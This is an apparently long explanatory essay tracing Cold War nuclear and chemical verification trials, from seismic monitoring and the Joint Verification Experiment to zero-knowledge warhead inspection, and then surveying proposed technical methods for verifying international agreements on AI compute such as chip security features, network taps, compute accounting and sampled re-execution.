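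The seismologists wanted to test the idea that high-frequency ground vibrations could reveal muffled explosions. These vibrations, at 30 or 40 cycles a second, fade before they cross a continent, so stations abroad miss them. Jack Evernden, Charles Archambeau and a colleague had calculated that 40 stations recording these vibrations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit even if the tester muffled the explosion in a large cavity. They assumed that the Soviet Union had quiet enough sites and that its rock carried high-frequency vibrations well.

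*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes how the stations could check this. Soviet crews drilled holes 70 to 100 m deep into granite, where there is less noise than at the surface. The full set of instruments could record anything from 100 vibrations a second to one an hour. In July 1986, portable instruments at Karkaralinsk had already recorded a magnitude 4.6 earthquake 626 km away, with clear vibrations up to at least 30 a second. Cochran reported that the early data fitted the assumptions. That was encouraging, but Archambeau had helped make the assumptions and also chaired the project's science committee.

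The Soviet government would not let the stations record Soviet nuclear tests. It resumed testing in February 1987, and before each test an officer flew in and sealed the instruments. Getting the team back to restart them took so long that the stations were off about half the time over the next two months. NRDC received official advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never announced before.

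The teams therefore used chemical explosives. In September 1987 they set off charges of 10 and 20 tons near the Soviet site, with three American congressmen and reporters as guests. They did the same in Nevada the following April, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* described Velikhov watching a seismograph register a blast 130 miles away. These charge sizes were sensible because a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled by a factor of 70, the largest factor measured in salt, would look like a blast of roughly 14 tons. But everyone at the seismographs knew when to expect the signal. Under a real ban, an analyst would have to notice it without warning and distinguish it from a mining blast.

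The American half of the project went badly because the Reagan administration restricted the Soviet seismologists' visas. The scientists could visit the Nevada sites only if they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring method. Moscow refused, and its scientists had seven days in the country. They helped choose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps in La Jolla, California.

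Lynn Sykes and Eugene Herrin, a Texan geophysicist, sat on the project's science committee. According to Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, both had been independent members of the delegation that negotiated the 150-kiloton limit in Moscow in 1974. Younger scientists from the University of Nevada and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography did much of the fieldwork. One of them, William Walter, went on to study explosion monitoring at Livermore, and another, Joan Gomberg, became an earthquake specialist at the US Geological Survey.

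### The Joint Verification Experiment

CORRTEX, the method that the Soviet seismologists refused to watch, estimates a nuclear device's yield from the speed of its shock wave. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder measures how fast it shortens. Close to the explosion, a bigger yield drives a faster shock wave.

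The administration credited CORRTEX with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 and seismology with a factor of 2. A factor of 2 means that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But the chance of a 300-kiloton test being measured at 150 or less is only about one in 40, as van der Vink and Paine point out, and a cheater could not know in advance that the error would be in his favor.

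Seismologists could also reduce the uncertainty factor by combining several kinds of wave. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is *K* to the power 1/√*n*. Two methods with a factor of 2 give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. Recording a few explosions of known yield at the Soviet site would reduce the uncertainty further by removing the error that came from judging Soviet tests by Nevada's rock.

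CORRTEX had errors of its own. At around 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the device changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which few milliseconds of data the analyst uses. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, 4.5 milliseconds of data gave an average of 110 kilotons, while a better choice of 3.7 milliseconds gave 60. Choosing well takes experience of similar tests in similar rock, and the Americans had none from Kazakhstan.

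In 1988 the two governments agreed to compare the methods on real explosions. Soviet scientists brought their equipment to a test in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans took theirs to one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Seismographs recorded both explosions.

In Nevada, CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, but the State Department insisted that the test had complied. Distant Soviet seismographs gave 140 kilotons, the planned yield, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that American equipment had registered an American violation. The two readings are less than 20 percent apart, well within the uncertainty that the administration itself claimed for CORRTEX. One test could not show which method was better, but it made it hard to argue that seismology was useless. For the Kazakh test, *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*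 (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) combined two seismic magnitudes to get 113 kilotons. The calibration curves dated from before the test, so they could not have been adjusted to suit the answer.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, as saying that the experiment's main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". According to the center's *Lab-to-Lab*, the experiment was also meant to help both countries agree on how to verify the 1974 treaty. Scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore first visited the secret Soviet weapons cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk in 1990 and 1991, and the laboratories' directors exchanged visits in February 1992.

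In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, approached Mikhailov in a hallway in Washington with a plan to turn the uranium from Soviet warheads into fuel for American power stations. Mikhailov later became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Under the resulting agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium between 1993 and 2013, enough for about 20,000 bombs, according to the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Steve Fetter* (2026). The Joint Verification Experiment was only partly responsible for the agreement, because Mikhailov was in Washington for a workshop that NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists had arranged.

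### The experiment and the treaty

In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the head of the verification-hardware firm Amodo, writing as tomsmilton, calls the Joint Verification Experiment "key to the development and adoption" of nuclear verification technologies and wants Britain to host similar trials for AI. Most of the dates fit the claim about adoption.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
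| August 1986 | After four trials in Nevada, the Reagan administration says CORRTEX is accurate to a factor of 1.3 |
| August and September 1988 | Joint Verification Experiment |
| October 1988 | A Senate committee arranges briefings, because new verification rules seem possible before Reagan leaves office |
| 1 June 1990 | Bush and Gorbachev sign the new rules |
| 25 September 1990 | The Senate consents unanimously |
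| 24 October 1990 | Last Soviet nuclear test |
| 11 December 1990 | The treaty enters into force |

The Americans had already tried CORRTEX four times, so the experiment can't have been key to developing it, but it probably did matter for its adoption. Hecker (2017), a former director of Los Alamos, credits the experiment with removing an obstacle to ratification. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990), American experts had calibrated their seismic methods with on-site measurements, learned more about the Soviet sites and improved their analysis. Together these changes lowered their estimates of past Soviet yields. The committee could then rule out any major violation, though not a few slight ones. It judged the new rules good enough to police the limit.

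Still, more than twenty months passed between the second explosion and the signing. In that time Bush replaced Reagan and the Cold War came close to ending. Both countries had also said for years that they were observing the limit. The experiment removed an obstacle that the Reagan administration had largely created by insisting on CORRTEX before it would ask the Senate to ratify the treaty.

CORRTEX needs a hole beside a declared test, so it cannot detect secret tests and is no help in policing a complete ban. A senior Pentagon official wrote soon after leaving office in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX was time not spent on a ban. Paine, who quoted the official with van der Vink, was not neutral, since he worked for NRDC, which campaigned for a ban, but the official was from the other side.

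The new rules let each country inspect the other's tests above 35 kilotons and measure those above 50 on site. Under these rules, Soviet teams measured two American tests before American testing stopped in 1992. The Americans never measured a Soviet one, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks before the treaty took effect. The 1996 ban on all tests relies mainly on remote sensors, including seismographs like those the administration had dismissed.

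### A warhead on the Black Sea

Cochran and Velikhov thought of their next trial on a flight back from the Nevada blasts in April 1988. The Soviet Union wanted the START talks to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. American officials replied that nobody could verify such a limit, because the missiles are small and the nuclear ones look much like the conventional ones. The US Navy also refused to confirm or deny that any ship carried nuclear weapons.

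Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away a detector could find a warhead, a question that a trial could settle. Valeri Barsukov, who ran a geochemistry institute, claimed that a detector would work from kilometres away. Sagdeev doubted this. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), which his group worked on with Americans, put the range for an unshielded warhead at tens of metres.

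On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy anchored the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta with one nuclear-armed missile in its launch tubes. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran 2011) reports that Yuli Khariton, who had led Soviet bomb design since the 1940s, objected strenuously and Gorbachev overruled him. Cochran had spent $70,000 on two germanium detectors, one of which broke on the way. His team had four other physicists: Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland, Lee Grodzins of MIT, Harvey Lynch of Stanford and Martin Zucker of Brookhaven National Laboratory. The Soviet side brought more than two dozen scientists.

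| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium crystal | On the launch tube, about 70 cm from the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Three other portable gamma-ray detectors, one American and two Soviet | Close to the warhead | Less precise, so they added little |
| Large Soviet gamma-ray detector on a passing ship | Alongside the cruiser | Picked up the ship's steel but not the warhead |
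| Soviet gamma-ray telescope on a truck | On shore | Found nothing, though it had reportedly located the warhead from 40 feet in port |
| Soviet neutron detectors on helicopters | Flying past | Found the warhead from up to 76 m |

The joint study was right, not Barsukov. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) recorded 393 gamma rays a second on the loaded launch tube, 36 on the empty one beside it and 11 on the deck. Natural radiation on the ship varied by a factor of two over 30 m, so a detector that only counted rays might have missed the warhead from more than 2 to 5 m away. Their germanium detector also measured each ray's energy. Uranium-235 emits rays at 186 thousand electronvolts and plutonium-239 at 414 thousand, and almost none of either isotope is found on a ship outside a weapon. With ten minutes of counting, the detector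 could have identified them from about 4 m above the warhead.

A navy that wanted to cheat could defeat all this. A layer of tungsten inside the launch tube would have hidden the warhead from the germanium detector, though inspectors might notice the tungsten. The trial supported verification of warheads in known places on a cooperative ship, but it did not show that anyone could search a fleet.

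Cochran writes that he learned the night before that he would have only ten minutes at the warhead, while Fetter, in the 2026 interview, remembered the limit as five. By Cochran's account, a KGB officer stood over the two men to enforce the limit, but they added setup and calibration periods and came away with 24 minutes of data. The 1990 paper also gives 24 minutes, and it is a safer source on this point than either man's memory.

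Besides detecting the warhead, the readings showed traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, so the Soviet Union must have recycled reactor uranium into its weapons. Fetter and his colleagues concluded that a short measurement from a few positions reveals no sensitive design information, but Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. Cochran later heard that scientists at Livermore had compared the spectrum with a library of American designs and worked out that the warhead had two stages and burned highly enriched uranium. He thought this was harmless. But how much a measurement reveals depends on what the other side already knows, which a host cannot be sure of.

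The trial had little direct political effect. In September 1989 the two governments agreed to set the cruise-missile dispute aside and finish START. Cochran suggested to Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both navies store their tactical nuclear weapons ashore. Powell refused in December, partly because "an effective verification regime has not been found". In September 1991 President Bush took the weapons off surface ships anyway, and Gorbachev followed a week later. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Cochran believes politicians pay more attention to a demonstration in front of reporters than to a scholarly paper, and the coverage supports him. But neither president used the method he had demonstrated.

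Several of the Soviet weapons scientists told Fetter they had never met an American before. The work was an early step in his long career in government. He had learned to identify isotopes from gamma rays during his doctorate and spent about a year at Livermore before joining Maryland in 1988. He later worked at the State Department, at the Pentagon with Ashton Carter, and for five years in the White House science office under President Obama.

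### Britain inspects itself

Britain's trials concerned chemical weapons rather than nuclear ones, though some people who now cite them as a model for AI don't mention this. Governments in Geneva were negotiating a chemical weapons ban that would let any member demand a sudden inspection, called a "challenge inspection", of a suspicious site in another country. The idea came largely from a 1986 British proposal, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament. Such an inspection could take foreigners into a military laboratory that had nothing to do with chemical weapons but held many other secrets.

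The Ministry of Defence therefore tried it in a two-year programme of six practice inspections at government sites, including particularly sensitive ones, according to a minister's account in Hansard (1990). Inspectors tried to establish that a site was complying, and its staff tried to help them while protecting other sensitive information. The United Kingdom presented the results to the Geneva conference in July 1990 in a 25-page analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990).

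The practice inspections helped to develop managed access, in which a host may cover equipment, switch off screens or let inspectors choose only some of the rooms to see, but must then find another way to satisfy them. The chemical weapons convention, signed in 1993, includes rules for managed access. Because the inspectors and hosts in these exercises all worked for the British government, officials could learn what they would need to hide but not how a suspicious foreign inspector would react. In the convention's first 25 years no country demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody has tested the procedure on a real dispute.

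The public record does not name the people who took part, so their careers are hard to trace. The ministry kept practising, and Hansard (1999) mentions another simulated challenge inspection that June. Britain also used the approach in nuclear work with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. A UK government report (2010) describes this as the first attempt by a nuclear and a non-nuclear state to do such research together. One part dealt with managed access and the other with information barriers, devices that measure a warhead and show the inspector only "pass" or "fail".

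### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier has to measure secret data about a warhead in order to check it, even though it hides that data from the inspector. The inspector may suspect that the host has rigged the electronics to show "pass", and the host may suspect that the inspector has rigged them to store the data. Fetter and Cochran had run into a version of this problem in December 1991, when they presented a paper in Moscow on how to authenticate a warhead without revealing its design. Fetter preferred to compare each warhead with a template, a warhead that both sides accepted as genuine. But the template's measurements contained much of the design, and he did not know how to protect them.

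In 2014 Alexander Glaser of the Princeton programme, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method in *Nature* for inspecting warheads without revealing secret information about them. Goldston was a physicist who had run Princeton's fusion laboratory. Barak, a cryptographer at Microsoft, knew about zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Computer scientists had invented them in the 1980s for mathematical statements.

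The three explained the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups with equal numbers of marbles, and she wants to convince Bob that they are equal without telling him the number. She privately fills two buckets so that adding a cup's marbles will bring each to 100. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket, then counts. If he finds 100 in both, the cups almost certainly matched, and he still doesn't know how many marbles either cup held.

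In the warhead version, neutrons take the place of marbles. The detectors contain tiny droplets of liquid in a gel, and a fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. They have no electronics to rig. An inspection would go like this:

1. The two sides agree on a template, for example a warhead that the inspector picks from a deployed missile.
2. The host privately exposes sets of detectors to neutrons, so that each detector already holds some bubbles. The number is whatever the template would leave short of an agreed total.
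3. The inspector decides at random which preloaded set goes behind the template and which goes behind the warhead under inspection.
4. A machine fires the same number of neutrons through each warhead, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles and the template lets through enough neutrons at one position to make 3,000. The host preloads that detector with the other 2,000. Neutrons arrive at random, so the count will vary between exposures, typically by the square root of the total, which here is about 71. With a genuine warhead, the detector should read 5,000, give or take 71.

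Suppose the host submits a fake with some of its heavy metal missing, which lets through 3,300. The detector reads 5,300, which is 300 too many, or a little over four times the normal spread. Chance produces an error that large, in either direction, only about once in 45,000 readings. A subtler fake that let through 3,100 would be only 1.4 spreads above the expected total and might pass. If the inspector runs the neutron source ten times longer, with ten times the preload, the expected total is 50,000 with a spread of about 224. The subtler fake then reads 1,000 bubbles too high, or about four and a half spreads.

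A dishonest host would try to preload a special detector with 1,700 for the fake, because 1,700 plus 3,300 also makes 5,000. The random choice in step 3 is meant to stop this. If the inspector swaps the two sets, the template reads 4,700 and the fake reads 5,300 instead of 5,000. The host has a one in two chance of going undetected, which falls to one in 1,024 if the inspector repeats the procedure ten times with fresh detectors.

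The inspector learns nothing about the warhead's design from a match, because every detector reads about 5,000, which the inspector could have predicted before the test. Behind a thick part of the warhead, where only 1,000 neutrons register, the host will have preloaded the detector with 4,000.

The random variation could still reveal information about the warhead. If the host put exactly 2,000 bubbles in the detector, only the 3,000 from the warhead would vary, with a spread of about 55 instead of 71. An inspector with many readings might notice this and work out the 3,000. So the host must let the preload vary at random as well, by exposing the detector to a neutron source instead of counting out bubbles. The total then has a spread of 71, whatever share of it came through the warhead.

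Physicists had known about the template problem since at least 1991, and cryptographers had known about zero-knowledge proofs for longer, but someone had to bring the two together. This is good evidence that a mixed team can produce a method that neither field had found alone. It doesn't show how often mixed teams succeed, because there is no published list of those that produced nothing.

### From simulation to the laboratory

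Glaser, Barak and Goldston had tested their scheme only in computer simulations of a test object without nuclear material. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, then a doctoral student at Princeton, built a physical version with Glaser, Goldston and Francesco d'Errico, a specialist in bubble detectors. They fired neutrons at patterns of steel and aluminium cubes and compared the preloaded detectors. The system, described in *Nature Communications*, could confirm that two patterns matched without revealing the pattern.

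Scott Kemp and three colleagues at MIT proposed a different system the same year. Kemp had taken his doctorate in the Princeton programme and then advised the State Department. A bomb made of the wrong isotopes can give much the same result as a real one when tested with fast neutrons, so his group used gamma rays, which each isotope absorbs at its own exact energies. The rays that get through the warhead hit a foil, and detectors record what the foil scatters back. Only the host knows what is in the foil, so the inspector can't separate the warhead's effect on the measurement from the foil's.

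The 2016 MIT paper was a simulation, though people sometimes cite it as a laboratory demonstration. Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian did the experiment two years later. They used uranium plates in plastic as a stand-in for the warhead and could distinguish it from hoaxes in which lead replaced the uranium. In 2019 Ezra Engel and Danagoulian demonstrated a version that uses slower neutrons and can also distinguish isotopes. More recent proposals include running a neural network on encrypted measurements, which would bring back the electronics that the bubble detectors had made unnecessary.

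None of these experiments used a real warhead. The method shows only that two objects match, so if the template is a fake, every matching fake passes. The inspector still needs strong evidence that the template came from a working weapon. A fake might also match a real warhead from one direction but not another, so the inspector has to choose angles that the host can't predict.

Honest hosts also face a risk, because the design stays secret only if the readings match. If two genuine warheads differ slightly in manufacture, or if someone misaligns one by a few millimetres, the readings will differ and the inspector will learn something about the design where they do. Engineers would have to work out how much real warheads of one type vary, and only the weapons laboratories can measure that.

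No treaty has used zero-knowledge inspection. The radiation checks under New START could only confirm that an object was not nuclear, and no American-Russian treaty required a country to prove that a particular warhead was genuine before taking it apart. With New START gone, there is no agreement under which the method could be used. Philippe, one of its developers, went on to study French fallout. Barak, another developer, became a professor at Harvard and joined OpenAI in 2024 to work on AI safety.

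## Technical assessments: what AI verification requires people to know

The nuclear trials involved real explosions and, on the *Slava*, a real warhead. AI verification has had only a few small trials, so most claims about the skills it needs come from desk studies, in which researchers read existing proposals, questioned experts and tried to work out how a determined government would cheat.

### Three assessments

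Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, went into the most detail. Mauricio Baker had already reviewed nuclear verification for lessons on AI. The group took its starting point from the IAEA, which checks that a state's declarations are both correct and complete, and divided AI verification into four jobs:

- checking that a declared computation really happened as the prover describes it
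- checking that it obeyed the rules
- checking that known data centres did no undeclared work
- checking that there are no hidden data centres

They listed more than 20 methods, looked for a way around each one, sought a remedy and repeated the process. They stopped when going further would have required a separate research project. They also interviewed 18 experts in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations, mainly to find mistakes in their own findings. The interviewers could show an expert a draft diagram and ask what was missing, which is a good way to find gaps but unlikely to reveal whether the expert would have taken a different approach from the start.

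*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon each verification method could be ready. International inspectors could start counting chips and putting up cameras in data centres immediately. Engineers could probably design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device in under two years, then attach it to existing chips. The vast majority of the other methods need years of research first.

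*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford, assesses several kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may sharply cut the computing power a given ability requires. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover.

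| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

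The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic about current verification. Its list of what verifiers can check today or in the near future includes the amount and location of computing power and how much of it is used for training. The difference is probably due to who is being inspected, since a company that wants to cooperate is much easier to check than a government that wants to cheat.

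All three assessments conclude that verifiable rules for data centres are achievable with enough work, but they aren't independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote the Baker and Oxford reports, Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and his own, and Baker's group thanked Scher, Thiergart and Harack for comments. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field whose first workshop on treaties drew about 40 people, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

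### Six layers

Baker's group sorted the most promising methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle do all four jobs without help from the others:

1. security features inside AI chips
2. network taps
3. sensors that measure a chip's power use and other physical signs of its activity
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

The last three rely on the difficulty of keeping hundreds of employees quiet. They need little new technology, so governments could start them soonest.

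The group calls the layers "largely independent", and the chance of catching a violation depends heavily on how true that is. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a particular violation and all were independent, the cheat would escape once in 64 attempts. But a government that confines the work to a small, loyal team might defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and much of the espionage together. Taps and sensors would both send their data to a secure computing facility for checking, so a single flaw there could undo both. With both weaknesses, the six layers would be equivalent to three, and the cheat would escape once in eight attempts.

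### Checking a chip and its software

A government that relies on a chip's built-in security features has to know that the factory built the chip it promised. Inspectors would pick chips at random, strip them layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. They would compare the pictures with the layout the maker disclosed, then work back from the layout to the circuit. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by photographing a different layer on each of many copies. The method destroys the chips, much as the IAEA's old laboratory tests destroyed its samples.

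Chip companies already scan chips to find faults and fight patent cases, so some people have the skill. Nobody yet has a dependable way to match a scanned chip to the code its designers wrote. The design may also contain a deliberate weakness that a perfect match would not reveal. Researchers have sabotaged chips by altering only the impurities in the silicon, without adding parts or changing the layout. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) calls such changes nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Baker's group is more hopeful that a close look at a few layers could find some subtle sabotage.

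Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. If it works, that software can record each job and sign a certificate identifying the model, code and data that produced a result. A specialist in this area has to understand cryptographic keys and the lowest levels of a chip's software, and be good at breaking both.

A prover could cheat in several ways. The chip's maker normally decides which software counts as approved, and under a treaty between the United States and China the maker might be on the prover's side. The prover could also delete an incriminating certificate, so the chip would need a tamper-proof count of the certificates it has issued. Or the prover could disguise a model in memory as ordinary data, so the software would need to recognise disguised models.

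The record of these features is mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 flaws disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Apple's phones, though, are much harder to break into than they were ten years ago. But engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

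Cankaya proposes that rival governments each bring their own computers and compare the answers, instead of trying to build complex chips that both can trust. Nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build inspection electronics that both sides trusted, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

### Network taps

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a tap at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world.

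1. All traffic passes through a gateway, which overwrites the spare fields in each message and evens out its timing, because an operator could hide signals in either.
2. The gateway calculates hashes of the contents and sends only those to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents.
3. A piece of fused optical fibre, with no electronics in it, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else went out.
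4. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes. The operator has to produce the matching contents inside a secure facility, where computers check them against the declared work.

The gateway needs random numbers to fill the spare fields, and whoever chose them could use them to send a message. To prevent this, each side's device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. The designers think a small engineering team could build a demonstration in a few months with fairly cheap parts.

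The gateway makes it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, though it can't stop the computation itself. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a way to measure how hard. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The verifier repeats the declared computation and checks how well the re-run predicts each token that left the building. A token that was nearly certain in the re-run can hide almost nothing, while a token with a one in two chance can hide about one bit.

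At one bit per token, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take 8 trillion tokens, while a page of text would take only a few thousand. A tap of this kind would therefore be good at stopping someone from taking out a secretly trained model, but would do little to stop a short answer to a forbidden question from getting out.

Operators could also bypass the cable, for example by sending radio signals or varying the current in a power line. Cankaya thinks keeping such channels below a few kilobits per second is far more achievable than closing them. Even one kilobit per second adds up to about 11 megabytes a day, or thousands of pages of text.

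Taps inside the data centre would show more, but they are harder to build. The links between individual chips carry terabytes a second, and their designs are proprietary. Even the slower links between servers would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so a tap there could keep only a sample. Baker's group says nobody has yet solved the problem of working out from such a sample whether the chips did only what the prover claimed. People working on this problem need to know about high-speed networks and optics, and about how others have hidden messages in ordinary traffic.

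### Power meters and missing chip-hours

Sensors would support a method called compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up how long the chips were running and subtracts the time the declared work needed. The remainder is the time the prover could have spent on undeclared work.

Estimating how much time the work needed is the difficult part. A chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical speed that it achieves, ranges from under 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job and the engineers' skill.

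Suppose a prover has 10,000 chips that run for a 30-day month, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. It declares enough work to fill the month at 50 percent utilisation, the highest rate the verifier thinks anyone can reach. If the prover's engineers have quietly reached 60 percent, they finish the work in 6 million chip-hours and have 1.2 million left over, equivalent to nearly 1,700 undeclared chips running all month. Baker's group treats the use of thousands of chips for several months as large enough to need verification, so a ten-point error in the verifier's estimate comes close to hiding a serious violation.

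If the verifier assumes 60 percent to be safe, an honest prover who reaches only 50 percent can't account for a sixth of its time and looks guilty.

Power readings can narrow the range, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. But the relationship between power and work changes with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moving in and out of memory, the age of the chip and even the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, throughput rose and fell by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. A verifier who calibrated the power readings on its own chips could be wrong about a foreign model, as American analysts were about Soviet tests when they relied on calibrations from Nevada's rock.

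### Re-running a sample

Re-execution gives the verifier direct evidence about a job. The prover logs every job, and the verifier reruns a random sample on computers it trusts.

If the verifier re-runs 1 percent of the logged jobs, each falsified job has a 99 percent chance of being missed. If 100 jobs are falsified, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the verifier has about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. With 300 falsified jobs, that chance rises to about 95 percent.

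This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false job. If it does so only half the time, the chances fall.

| Falsified jobs | Chance of catching at least one, if every re-run of a false job exposes it | If only half do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The number of jobs a verifier has to re-run doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre. If 1 percent of the jobs in a log are false, 300 random re-runs give the verifier a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the log holds a hundred thousand jobs or a hundred million. Cankaya calculates that if only 0.1 percent are false, the verifier needs 3,000 re-runs for the same chance.

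These figures don't help if the prover does its forbidden work on undeclared chips. A prover with 10,000 declared chips and 2,000 hidden ones can do all of that work on the hidden ones and log none of it. The log then contains no falsified jobs, so the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99⁰, or zero. Even if the verifier re-ran every logged job, it would find nothing wrong.

A predictable sample fails in the same way. If the prover knows which 1 percent of jobs the verifier will choose, it can run those honestly and falsify the rest. It doesn't need a leaked list to do this. For example, if the verifier always picks short jobs because its computers are small, the prover can put its violations in long ones. So the prover should have to hand over hashes of the whole log before the verifier chooses jobs at random.

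Some frauds require only one false entry. A developer might log a training run as 10,000 segments and splice together parts of two different runs. Only the segment at the join would fail a re-run, so re-running a random 1 percent of segments would have a 1 in 100 chance of catching it. Baker's group instead recommends running a test that takes little computation on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

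An honestly reported job can also fail a re-run, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Baker's group gives the example of a number format that can't go above 127. Adding 50 to 127 leaves the total at 127, and subtracting 50 then gives 77. If the computer combines the 50 and the −50 first, the result is 127. AI chips add thousands of numbers at a time in an order that can vary.

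Cankaya lists what the prover has to record so that a job can be repeated exactly, including the chip type, the model's weights, the software versions, how the engineers divided the work among chips and how many requests each chip handled at once. Cankaya has shown that this works on a small open model. Without these records, false alarms would soon overwhelm the inspectors. If one honest job in 1,000 failed to match and the verifier re-ran 10,000 jobs a day, it would have ten suspected violations a day.

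A dishonest prover might also write fake training code that only copies finished weights hidden in the data. Researchers have tested some defences, such as making the prover use the data in a random order. But these experiments have been limited, and a random order is impossible in reinforcement learning, where the model generates some of its own data during training.

All this calls for people who understand both how AI software behaves on real chips and how to design a sample. It also calls for a secure place to re-run the jobs, because they contain trade secrets and customers' data. Cankaya proposes a sealed room inside the prover's data centre with at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result would leave the room unless all three agreed. The room would be a larger version of the information barriers that nuclear laboratories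 built for warheads, and it raises the same worry that the electronics could be rigged.

### Proofs of computation

A zero-knowledge proof, an idea the Princeton group adapted to warheads, could make the sealed room unnecessary. The prover would run a special program alongside the declared job and hand over a short proof that the job produced the stated output.

Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the job itself. In one system that Cankaya describes, a single AI chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. That is far too slow for proving every request, but one chip could prove a sample of 300 such requests in just under three days.

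The leading models are much larger. The proof systems also work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, and reproducing the exact rounding inside a proof is an open problem. Most systems require the developer to publish the model's architecture, which companies prefer to keep secret. Specialists in this area are cryptographers who can write very fast code for AI chips.

### Hidden data centres

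Satellites can help find a large data centre, but a government might build one underground, under water or inside an ordinary factory, or spread the work over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips, because few companies can make them and it is easier to watch those companies' factories than to search a large territory for data centres. Inspectors would check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They would also have to trace the millions of chips already in use, whose locations nobody has verified.

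A chip could also help to prove its location. Servers at known places would send it a message, and the chip would sign its reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 km from the server. But if somebody extracts the key, another device can reply in the chip's place.

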